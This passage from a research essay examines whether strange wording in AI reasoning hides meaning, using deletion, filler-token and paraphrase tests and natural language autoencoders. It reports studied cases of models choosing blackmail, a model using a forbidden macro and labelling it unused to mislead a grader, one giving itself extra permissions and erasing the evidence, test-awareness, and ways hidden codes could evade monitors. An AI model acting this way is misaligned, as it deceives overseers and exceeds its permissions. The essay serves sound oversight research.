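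The two sides still disagree about what happens if developers do nothing to keep reasoning readable. Sceptics note that models from many other companies match or beat o3 while reasoning in something much closer to ordinary English. Schoen answers that those companies may have trained their models' reasoning to look readable, directly or by accident. That may be true, but if we assume every readable model had such training, no readable model can count as evidence against Schoen's view. Companies could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how they trained their models' reasoning.

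What the strange words mean matters more to the question of a representation gap than how they arose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya identified meanings such as "the people checking" and "the grader", which English expresses easily. That fits shorthand or drift. The words nobody has decoded could still be different, and outsiders can't test them by deletion because OpenAI doesn't give them o3's raw reasoning to edit.

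In the comments on 1a3orn's post, Jose suggested that the model has come to depend on the odd words even though they aren't part of the argument, perhaps because each one gives it another pass through its layers. Schoen strongly agreed with this middle position. If they're right, removing the words should reduce accuracy slightly.

### Edits can mislead in both directions

Deleting text can look more harmful than it is because, as Jose noted, it leaves the model in an unfamiliar situation. Experiments with other kinds of edits suggest that tests can also underestimate the harm.

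In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which models sometimes decide to blackmail someone. They tested whether inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning would change the decision. Sentences written by a person or taken from other reasoning texts had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail completely. An edit can therefore hide an idea's influence when the new wording doesn't fit the model's reasoning.

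A model can also rewrite an idea after someone removes it. Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly to keep a given idea out of the rest of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Statements of the plan were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects. A single deletion might not have revealed the plan's importance, because the model could have written the plan again.

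Inserting unfamiliar text into a model's reasoning doesn't always do much harm to its answers. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the reasoning of nine open models at various points. In one version, they inserted random characters until these made up a third of a step and it became unreadable. In another, they replaced the step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph. When the models continued from there, in most cases they reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts on nearly every problem.

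That makes it harder to attribute a large fall in accuracy to unfamiliarity alone, at least when a model can keep reasoning after the edit. But von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models could already solve, and the models may recover less well on harder ones. Recovering from noise could also more than triple the length of the reasoning. A deletion test should therefore record length as well as accuracy. If a model still gets the right answer but has to write three times as much, the deleted passage may have been useful.

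### Calculating over dots

A real drop in accuracy after deleting words may be unrelated to what the words meant. When a model processes later tokens, it can use the internal states it computed at earlier ones, even meaningless ones. A row of dots therefore gives it room for more parallel computation, though not for a longer chain of serial steps.

Pfau and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with meaningless filler tokens than when they answered immediately. They also trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters, to use filler on 3SUM, a puzzle about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Filler helped more as the lists got longer, up to a length of 12, even though the models without filler had trained for five times as many steps. This showed that a transformer could calculate over filler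 tokens, but left open whether large models would do so without special training.

They now do. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition math problems without any written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45 to 51 per cent when the prompt included filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2:

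| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| Find a letter | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve linked equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equation shown is a shortened version of the original. Filler didn't help every model. A large Qwen model improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

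These gains might come from a change in how the model treats the prompt, so Brauer and colleagues tested whether the filler dots held information specific to the problem. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. While the model worked on one question, they replaced the internal information stored at its dots with that from the other question's dots. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. The model had stored different information at the dots for each question, even though the dots themselves were identical.

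When given examples and told not to reason in words, the reasoning model Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler in 71 per cent of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 to 39.2 per cent with 25 dots and to 45.8 per cent with counting. Filler-like text also appears without such an instruction. A commenter under 1a3orn's post observes that GPT-5's reasoning, as published by the evaluator METR, contains many blocks of dots, nearly all 16 dots long. Nobody has shown that GPT-5 calculates anything while writing them.

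Odd words could likewise serve only as places to calculate, but they may not do this very well. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the order of the counting or alphabet filler, the gain on a simple addition task shrank by about 10 points. A regular sequence seems to leave the model freer to work on the problem, so a jumble of words like "vantage" and "marinade" might help less than plain dots.

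A convincing test of odd text therefore needs several comparisons. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of questions right with its own text and 50 per cent after someone deletes the odd passages. If replacing those passages with dots of the same length brings accuracy back to 68 per cent, the words' meaning contributed little. If accuracy stays at 50 per cent, the words may have mattered, but the model may also be unused to dots in that position. Another test is to replace each odd passage with one of similar length that the model wrote for a different problem, which keeps the style but removes the relevant content. If that restores accuracy, the model needed the style or the extra positions, not the meaning of the original words.

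Resampling can then check the result without editing the text, by comparing continuations that happen to be odd with ones that happen to be plain. But a model may write strangely when it is already stuck, which would make the odd text look harmful even if it isn't. If editing and resampling agree despite their different weaknesses, the result is much more believable.

Even then, a passage the answer depends on may have an ordinary meaning. Deleting "Vantage 180, overshadow 40 parted" might make the answer about the pens wrong, but the line could still mean only "subtract 40 from 180".

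## Testing whether the content can be said in plain words

Researchers use paraphrase tests to find out whether a model's odd wording expresses something that plain English can't. They replace the wording with a plain version and compare how well the model does. If "Vantage 180, overshadow 40 parted" only means "subtract 40 from 180", the model should do just as well with the plain version. It should make more mistakes if the paraphrase loses part of the meaning.

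### How a paraphrase test works

1. Collect reasoning texts on questions with checkable answers, and cut each text off before it gives the answer.
2. Have a person or another model rewrite each text in plain words. The rewriter may use more space and define terms, but must not correct mistakes or add steps.
3. Put the rewrite in place of the original and let the model continue, for up to a fixed number of tokens, to an answer.
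4. Do the same with the original text, and again with no reasoning supplied.
5. Compare the accuracy $a$ in the three conditions:

$$\text{share of the benefit kept} = \frac{a_{\text{rewrite}} - a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{none}}}.$$

Suppose the model gets 40 per cent of questions right with no reasoning supplied, 80 per cent with the original reasoning and 76 per cent with the rewrite. The rewrite then keeps 36 of the 40 percentage points gained, or 90 per cent of the benefit.

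A tester can check whether the rewriter has added its own solution by planting errors in some of the originals and seeing whether they survive in the rewrites. The tester should also rewrite some reasoning that was already easy to follow. If accuracy falls just as much there, the rewriting caused the loss, and the loss is not evidence that words for the content are missing.

### What paraphrase tests have found

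Current open models rarely notice this kind of tampering, which matters because a model that noticed might behave differently. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models. They warned each model that someone might have altered its reasoning, paraphrased the first half of the text in half of the cases, and let the model continue. The models mostly did no better than chance at telling which texts had changed. When the researchers paraphrased one step and asked the models to find it, accuracy on a set of academic questions was in the low single digits. But the models found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of the time.

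A model could still do worse without detecting any change, because wording it didn't produce can affect it less than its own, as in Macar and colleagues' experiments. Turning near-gibberish into plain English also changes the text much more than rewording a readable sentence does.

A rewrite can fail even when the content is simple. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained a small model to reason in code. They took worked solutions to three kinds of puzzle, such as counting the business days between two dates, and used a fixed codebook to replace the numbers and key words. The logic stayed the same. Another model then reworded the coded reasoning, with instructions to keep its meaning and length. If $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the probability of the model's answer after the original text and $p_{\text{para}}$ is its probability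 after the reworded one, the score is

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}})}.$$

A score of zero means rewording made no difference, and a score near −1 means rewording made the answer very unlikely. A fall from 90 to 50 per cent scores about −0.74. But the score exaggerates small changes when the model is nearly certain. For example, a fall from 99 to 98 per cent scores −0.34, almost the same as a fall from 90 to 80. Testers should therefore report accuracy too.

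As Liu and colleagues expected, rewording hurt the coded model more than an ordinary one, although the difference faded late in training on one puzzle. But the code expressed nothing that English can't, and anyone with the codebook could have translated it into ordinary arithmetic. The test detected that the model depended on particular words, and a representation gap would produce the same result. Requiring the rewrite to keep the original length makes the test even less suitable for shorthand, which needs more words when written out.

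In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, Anthropic used a version of the test to look for information hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, for instance in the choice between bullets and numbers for a list. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase the reasoning in 9,000 math transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. It then trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. Each copy learned to reason in the style it was trained on, so this version of the test avoids making a model continue from unfamiliar wording.

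If a hidden code had contributed much to the results, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse, but the two copies performed very similarly on an internal math benchmark. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information in the reasoning that the model uses for math.

This is good evidence against a hidden code in that model's math, but it reveals little about strange text because Mythos Preview's reasoning was already consistently understandable. The test also covered only math without tools and used reasoning from an earlier version of the model, though one that had finished most of its reinforcement learning. It would miss a code that survives paraphrasing, such as one based on the order of the steps. The much denser reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote about card puzzles would be a harder test.

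### The card-puzzle passage in plain English

Anthropic printed part of that reasoning without naming the game or translating the notation, so the reading below is this report's interpretation. It is based on the passage and the usual rules of FreeCell, a solitaire game, without the starting layout of the cards.

In FreeCell, the player builds columns in which each card is one lower than the card it sits on and of the opposite colour. A few spare spaces, called cells, each hold one card. The standard game has four cells, but this one seems to have three. The passage lists the cards in the cells and the number of empty cells, which add up to three each time: "{6♠}+2", then "{6♠ 9♥}+1", then "{6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL".

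The word "cap" fits the rule for moving several cards together. A player really moves them one at a time and parks all but one of them in cells, so if no column is empty,

$$\text{largest stack that can move} = \text{empty cells} + 1.$$

With three empty cells, the limit is four cards. The model first writes "cap-4!!" for moving a stack onto the king of clubs. It then lists the cards that will be in the cells by then. All the cells will be full, so it corrects the limit to "chunk-cap-=-1", which means the stack can't move.

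Most of the other vocabulary also has a likely meaning:

| In the passage | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| t1, t2, t6, t8 | Columns of cards, of which FreeCell has eight |
| dig | Remove cards from a column to reach the ones below |
| celled | Put in a cell |
| drains | Leaves its cell |
| seat | A place where a card can legally go |
| ⟸ | Requires |
| rotator | The last free cell, used for short stays |
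| Skulls | This line of play fails |

The moves support this reading. The passage mentions putting the four of hearts on the five of clubs, the seven of clubs on the eight of hearts, the nine of hearts on the ten of spades, the jack of hearts on the queen of spades, the four of clubs on the five of diamonds, and the nine of diamonds on the ten of clubs. All six moves follow the FreeCell rule. A card picked at random would fit a given target only about one time in 25, so these are not random symbols.

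Near the end, the model works through a plan in four numbered steps. In plain English, it might read:

> The six of spades already fills one cell. Digging through column 1 puts the nine of hearts in another, and digging through column 2 puts the four of clubs in the last. Next, in column 6, the nine of diamonds and eight of spades can go on the ten of clubs, but the eight of hearts needs a cell, and all three are full.

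The model then tries column 6 before column 2. That puts the eight of hearts in the last cell, leaving none for the jack of diamonds, so the plan fails again.

The plain version has about two and a half times as many characters as the original steps, which is consistent with the original being shorthand. The difference in tokens could be smaller, because card symbols and arrows may take several tokens each.

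Some of the passage doesn't decode:

- The two of clubs "drains only at crack", but nothing in the excerpt explains "crack".
- The "chunk" is a stack of cards, but the excerpt doesn't list them.
- The passage refers to items (ii) and (iv) of a list that began earlier, and to something the model does "as always".
- "F-F-F-F-F" could stand for "full", "fail" or a curse.
- The number of skulls follows no clear rule. The same three cards in the cells get two skulls in one place and three in another.

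The gaps in the excerpt seem to come more from missing context than from ideas that English lacks, though "crack" could in principle name such an idea. The excerpt starts in the middle of the reasoning, so the model may well have used the word a page earlier in a way that made its meaning obvious.

Belshaw's guess that the passage is compressed, not written in a private language, therefore looks right for most of it. But a card game is an easy case, because people already have names for every card and move. The passage also omits why the model examined these plans and not others, and that choice may depend on judgements it never wrote down. And even a readable translation doesn't prove that the model could have worked from it. To test that, someone would have to give Mythos 5 the translation in place of the original passage and see whether it solves the puzzle as often. Outsiders probably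 can't do this, because the interfaces of leading closed models don't let users supply the reasoning, as Napa and colleagues note.

### The case for missing words

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) distinguishes a new language, which a reader could learn, from "alien reasoning", which would use concepts so unlike human ones that they had no straightforward translation. A paraphrase of alien reasoning, of any length, would lose some of the meaning.

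Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for machine concepts. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. One of their examples is a unit that OpenAI researchers found in a language model and named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name makes it easy to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment, and a new word would remind people that it probably doesn't.

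They compare the problem to translating the Dutch word "gezelligheid". English has no single word for it, but they explain it in one line as a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at cumbersome length. They object on practical grounds that, without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for coining words, but it doesn't show that explanations must fail.

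Their experiments don't go further than that. They added three new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google model, and trained only the vectors for those words. Two of the words expressed human requests, one for answers of a set length and the other for more varied answers. The third was meant to capture what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. When asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma gave answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. The difference in the example they print can be described in plain English, since the "good" answer was effusive and richly worded and the bad one was a refusal.

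### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a better case. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Because it wasn't trained on human games, it was freer than a language model to form concepts that people lack. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from the program's internal states.

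Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the internal states at move $t$ of the two lines, they searched for a vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \text{ for every } t.$$

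The constraint selects a direction that is stronger throughout the preferred line. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$ makes most entries zero, which keeps the concept simple.

The researchers discarded 97.6 per cent of the candidates as useless because they could not teach them to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest as already known, because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. The remaining candidates were new in the sense that they were absent from human play, but that does not mean they were impossible to describe.

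They taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, without any explanation in words. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
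| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and point out that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for odder moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped rule this out. The researchers made that comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions, but they didn't make it when they taught people.

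The study is some evidence that useful concepts can lack a name. The researchers describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and admit that any label oversimplifies it. Individual moves were easier to explain. One grandmaster said a surprising queen move was useful because it stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a later advance. The idea that connected this move with AlphaZero's moves in other positions was hard to state.

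The researchers used examples to avoid the problem of writing explanations, so they never tested whether explanations would have failed. They could test this by giving one group of players a written account of each concept and another group only the examples. If the examples helped and the written account didn't, however long or skilful it was, that would be evidence for a representation gap.

Even then, the concept could be conveyed in writing. The grandmasters learned from chess positions and sequences of moves, which anyone can write down in standard notation. A language model with an unnamed concept could likewise give examples of it. People learn a lot from examples, such as how to recognise a composer's style, and can use what they learn without being able to define it. A concept can therefore be teachable even if it has no name or short definition. A representation gap in the strong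 sense would require that neither explanations nor examples could convey the concept, even to experts.

### Asking a model what its words mean

An easier approach is to ask the model to define its own jargon. Models can sometimes describe how an unfamiliar word affects their output. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a follow-up to the argument for new words. They trained words that made a small Gemma model answer in a particular way, such as in one sentence or with flattery, without ever giving the model a definition. They then asked it what each word meant, replaced the word in the prompt with the model's definition, and measured how much of the effect remained.

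In the table, 0 per cent is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100 per cent is the behaviour in the examples used to train the word. Another model wrote the long definitions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions.

| Trained behaviour | New word | Long definition | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
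| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long definitions worked much better than single words, as expected for concepts that take a sentence or two to explain. But the researchers chose behaviours that English can describe, so the results can't show whether a model could explain a concept that people lack.

The failures are a reason for caution about a model's definitions. Gemma defined the word that made it use "like" more often as "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect. Training had started from the vector for "single", so Gemma seems to have given the word's old meaning, even though its new effect was at full strength.

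A definition can also work even when it looks wrong. When asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a request cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median reply of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". The phrase "lack answer" would baffle a human reader, but here it just means "keep it short".

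A model's explanation of real jargon is even weaker evidence, because no one knows the right definition in advance and a model can produce a fluent definition for a word that means nothing. It may also be inferring the meaning from context, as any other reader would. Napa and colleagues found that models were no better at spotting changes in their own reasoning than in another model's, which gives little reason to treat a model as an authority on what it wrote. A failed explanation, like o3's, isn't conclusive either.

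To test the definition of "crack" in the card puzzle, Anthropic could ask Mythos 5 to define the word in several separate conversations, replace the word with the most common answer, and let the model continue. It could then repeat the test with a deliberately wrong definition and with one from a different model that had read the same text. If Mythos 5 does as well with its own definition as with "crack", and worse with the wrong one, English can express what the word contributed. If it does equally well with the other model's definition, any careful reader could have worked out the meaning from the text.

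## Comparing the text with internal states read directly

A paraphrase test can show that a model works equally well from plain words, but it can't show what the model had computed when it wrote "crack" or "vantage". To learn that, researchers have to read the internal states behind the words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a tool for this, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns one internal state into a few short paragraphs of English.

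### How the tool works

Nobody knows the correct description of an internal state, so researchers can't train a translator on correct examples. An NLA avoids this problem by translating in both directions. One model, the verbalizer, describes a state in words. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the state from those words alone. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it.

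Both are modified copies of the model under study, which itself stays unchanged. Training repeats these steps many times:

1. Run the model on a text and record its internal state at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way up.
2. Put that state into the verbalizer's prompt, in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and let the verbalizer write a description of up to a few hundred tokens.
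3. Give the description to the reconstructor, which sees neither the state nor the original text, and have it produce a vector.
4. Measure the squared distance between this vector and the recorded state.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to make the distance smaller, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small distances.

If $h$ is the state and $z$ is the description, the two models together minimise the average of

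$$\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(z) \rVert^2 .$$

That formula does not require $z$ to be readable. A page of nonsense would score perfectly if the reconstructor could decode it, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Those runs are a small, well-documented case of training that makes a model's writing unreadable because no reader is involved.

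Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the descriptions readable mainly by choosing where training starts. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the corresponding internal states, and the reconstructor learned to recover the states from the lists. The researchers then began reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from this starting style. The writing still got steadily worse during training, which didn't surprise them, because they hadn't rewarded good writing.

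### Scoring the reconstruction

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared reconstruction error}}{\text{variance of the internal states}} .$$

The variance is the average squared distance of the states from their mean. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose that a state had only two numbers and that there were three states, with a mean of (3, 3):

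| State | Squared distance from the mean | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 4 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| (3, 5) | 4 | (4, 5) | 1 |
| (5, 1) | 8 | (4, 2) | 2 |
| Total | 16 | | 4 |

The FVE is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. Real states have thousands of numbers. The researchers first scale each state to the same length, so the score reflects a state's direction and not its size.

NLAs typically score 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from Claude's lists. The ones that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated had reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of reinforcement learning. The score for Google's Gemma-3-27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.61, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critical follow-up on the Alignment Forum.

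### What the unexplained part contains

An FVE of 0.61 leaves 39 per cent of the variance unexplained, but this 39 per cent isn't the share of the model's thinking that English can't express.

The Gemma figures show why. The unexplained share fell from 62 to 29 per cent in a day and a half of training, only because the translator improved; Gemma's internal states and the English language stayed the same. More training would probably have reduced the share further, since FVE tends to rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps.

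Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also limit the descriptions to under 500 tokens, although a state can reflect a much longer text. An idea that takes two pages to explain would count as unexplained, even if those two pages explained it perfectly.

Some of the remaining variance may have no effect on what the model does. It could be random variation, or a trace of an earlier calculation that no later layer uses. An error there lowers FVE as much as an equally large error in something that decides the next word. FVE is therefore not a reliable measure of how much important information a description leaves out.

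A better score doesn't reliably mean a more informative description either. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained information the researchers knew or expected to be in the state. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several skills during the training of NLAs for a small Qwen model. The descriptions got better at naming a plausible method for a math problem and the historical period of a book, then got worse at both, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that facts useful for reconstruction can crowd out facts useful to a human investigator.

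Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, might be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it. But a trigger can be an ordinary word, so this would be a limit on the model's access to its own states, not a limit of English.

### Planning a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They read the model's internal state at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, and the resulting description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

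To find out whether the model was using this plan, they edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting vectors, $\Delta$, should be the direction from a rabbit plan to a mouse plan. They then added it to the model's real state at the line break:

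$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This kind of intervention is called steering. With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the state outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" on the older Haiku 3.5, but for that model the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

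Adding a "mouse" direction might also just make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment largely avoids this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its states did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It then gave odd numbers more often than after steering in a random direction, although the edit didn't name any number for it to repeat. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

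In both experiments, the model had computed something it didn't write down, and a few English words were enough to describe and change it.

### Plain content missing from readable text

Anthropic uses NLAs to examine new models before release, and these audits have found more serious differences between internal states and text. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, one task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. The model used one anyway and put "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a presumed grader, but the model's written output contained no mention of a grader or of misleading it.

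Bazzani and Mossing recount another case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. NLAs also helped researchers find cases in the training of Claude Opus 4.8 where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output had mentioned.

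The most systematic evidence is about whether models suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer has a secret it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test, but a description of its internal state included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

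To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and used another model to check the descriptions for references to a test. They counted a transcript if it had at least one such reference. They found signs of suspicion in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never voiced suspicion in that test. The figure was 26 per cent for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and below 1 per cent for ordinary conversations with users.

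The researchers couldn't check directly what the model suspected, so they changed things that should affect its suspicion. Suspicion appeared more often in the descriptions when they steered the model towards representing a test, and less often when they steered it the other way. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, suspicion in the descriptions fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests. These results make it likely that the descriptions reflect something real about the model. The percentages are less meaningful, because checking 100 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would have raised them.

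All of this hidden content is easy to put into English, for example as "this is a test" or "the grader might notice". The text was readable but left this content out, so these failures are poor evidence for a representation gap.

Plain descriptions are also poor evidence against a gap, because a verbalizer can only produce words. If an internal state contained both a suspicion of being tested and some concept that English lacks, the description would include the suspicion and either omit the concept or replace it with something familiar. Collecting more plain descriptions won't by itself show researchers how much the descriptions leave out.

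NLAs have helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Across five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model switched to it, and hardly ever referred to other languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The model switched languages because of this data, not because English lacked a word it needed.

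### Invented detail

The descriptions often contain false statements. For the carrot couplet, the NLA's description included phrases such as "Wearing my white jacket", which are not in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of those about named people or things and 24 per cent of those about details. In a typical error, the NLA correctly identifies a passage as being about Korean royal records but names a specific chronicle that the passage doesn't mention.

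Anyone can check those claims against the text. Claims about the model's reasoning have no such check, and they may be just as unreliable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true when they recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to settle individual cases. They therefore look for recurring themes and confirm important findings by other means. For example, when Opus 4.6 reported the correct sum, 491, after a rigged calculator had returned 492, the descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance. A separate method, which traces how much internal features contribute to an output, supported that account.

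A short definition of "vantage" is the kind of specific claim that NLAs get wrong most often, so one description of one token isn't enough to tell what a strange word means.

### False descriptions that score well

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by rewording descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French before reconstruction. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. A code that depended on exact wording would have caused a larger drop.

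A code built from false but consistent statements could survive those changes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained NLAs for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and altered the descriptions that the NLAs first learned from. In one version, every description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within about an eighth of the training, presumably because it took up space and was the same for every state.

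In another version, Claude wrote descriptions that were meant to be entirely false, although it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. This NLA's FVE started at 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal NLA, but finished at 0.68 against 0.70. By then, 99.3 per cent of its claims were still implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning.

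One reason may be that the last token accounts for much of the score. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers that token, reached 0.67. Or the false claims may have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learned to decode. The model and its training set were small, so the result may not fully apply to Anthropic's NLAs, whose claims are plausible much more often. But it shows that a description with a high FVE can still be false.

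Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this point. If a verbalizer swapped "dog" and "cat" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor first swapped them back, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but human readers would be misled about which animal was meant. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the related philosophical objection that a description can contain enough information to identify an internal state and still be wrong about what that state does.

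Denamganaï also tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations, a model wrote a true summary and several fluent false ones with one or two details changed. Another model, the reader, then ranked the summaries using the NLA's description. The gain is the reader's improvement over its score with descriptions of the wrong states, as a share of the largest improvement possible. Going from 50 to 60 out of 100, for example, is a gain of 20 per cent. Readers could often tell which conversation a description belonged to. But when they had to pick the true summary from the close rivals, the gain was only 12 per cent for one model and about 25 per cent for another, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for a reader given the conversation itself.

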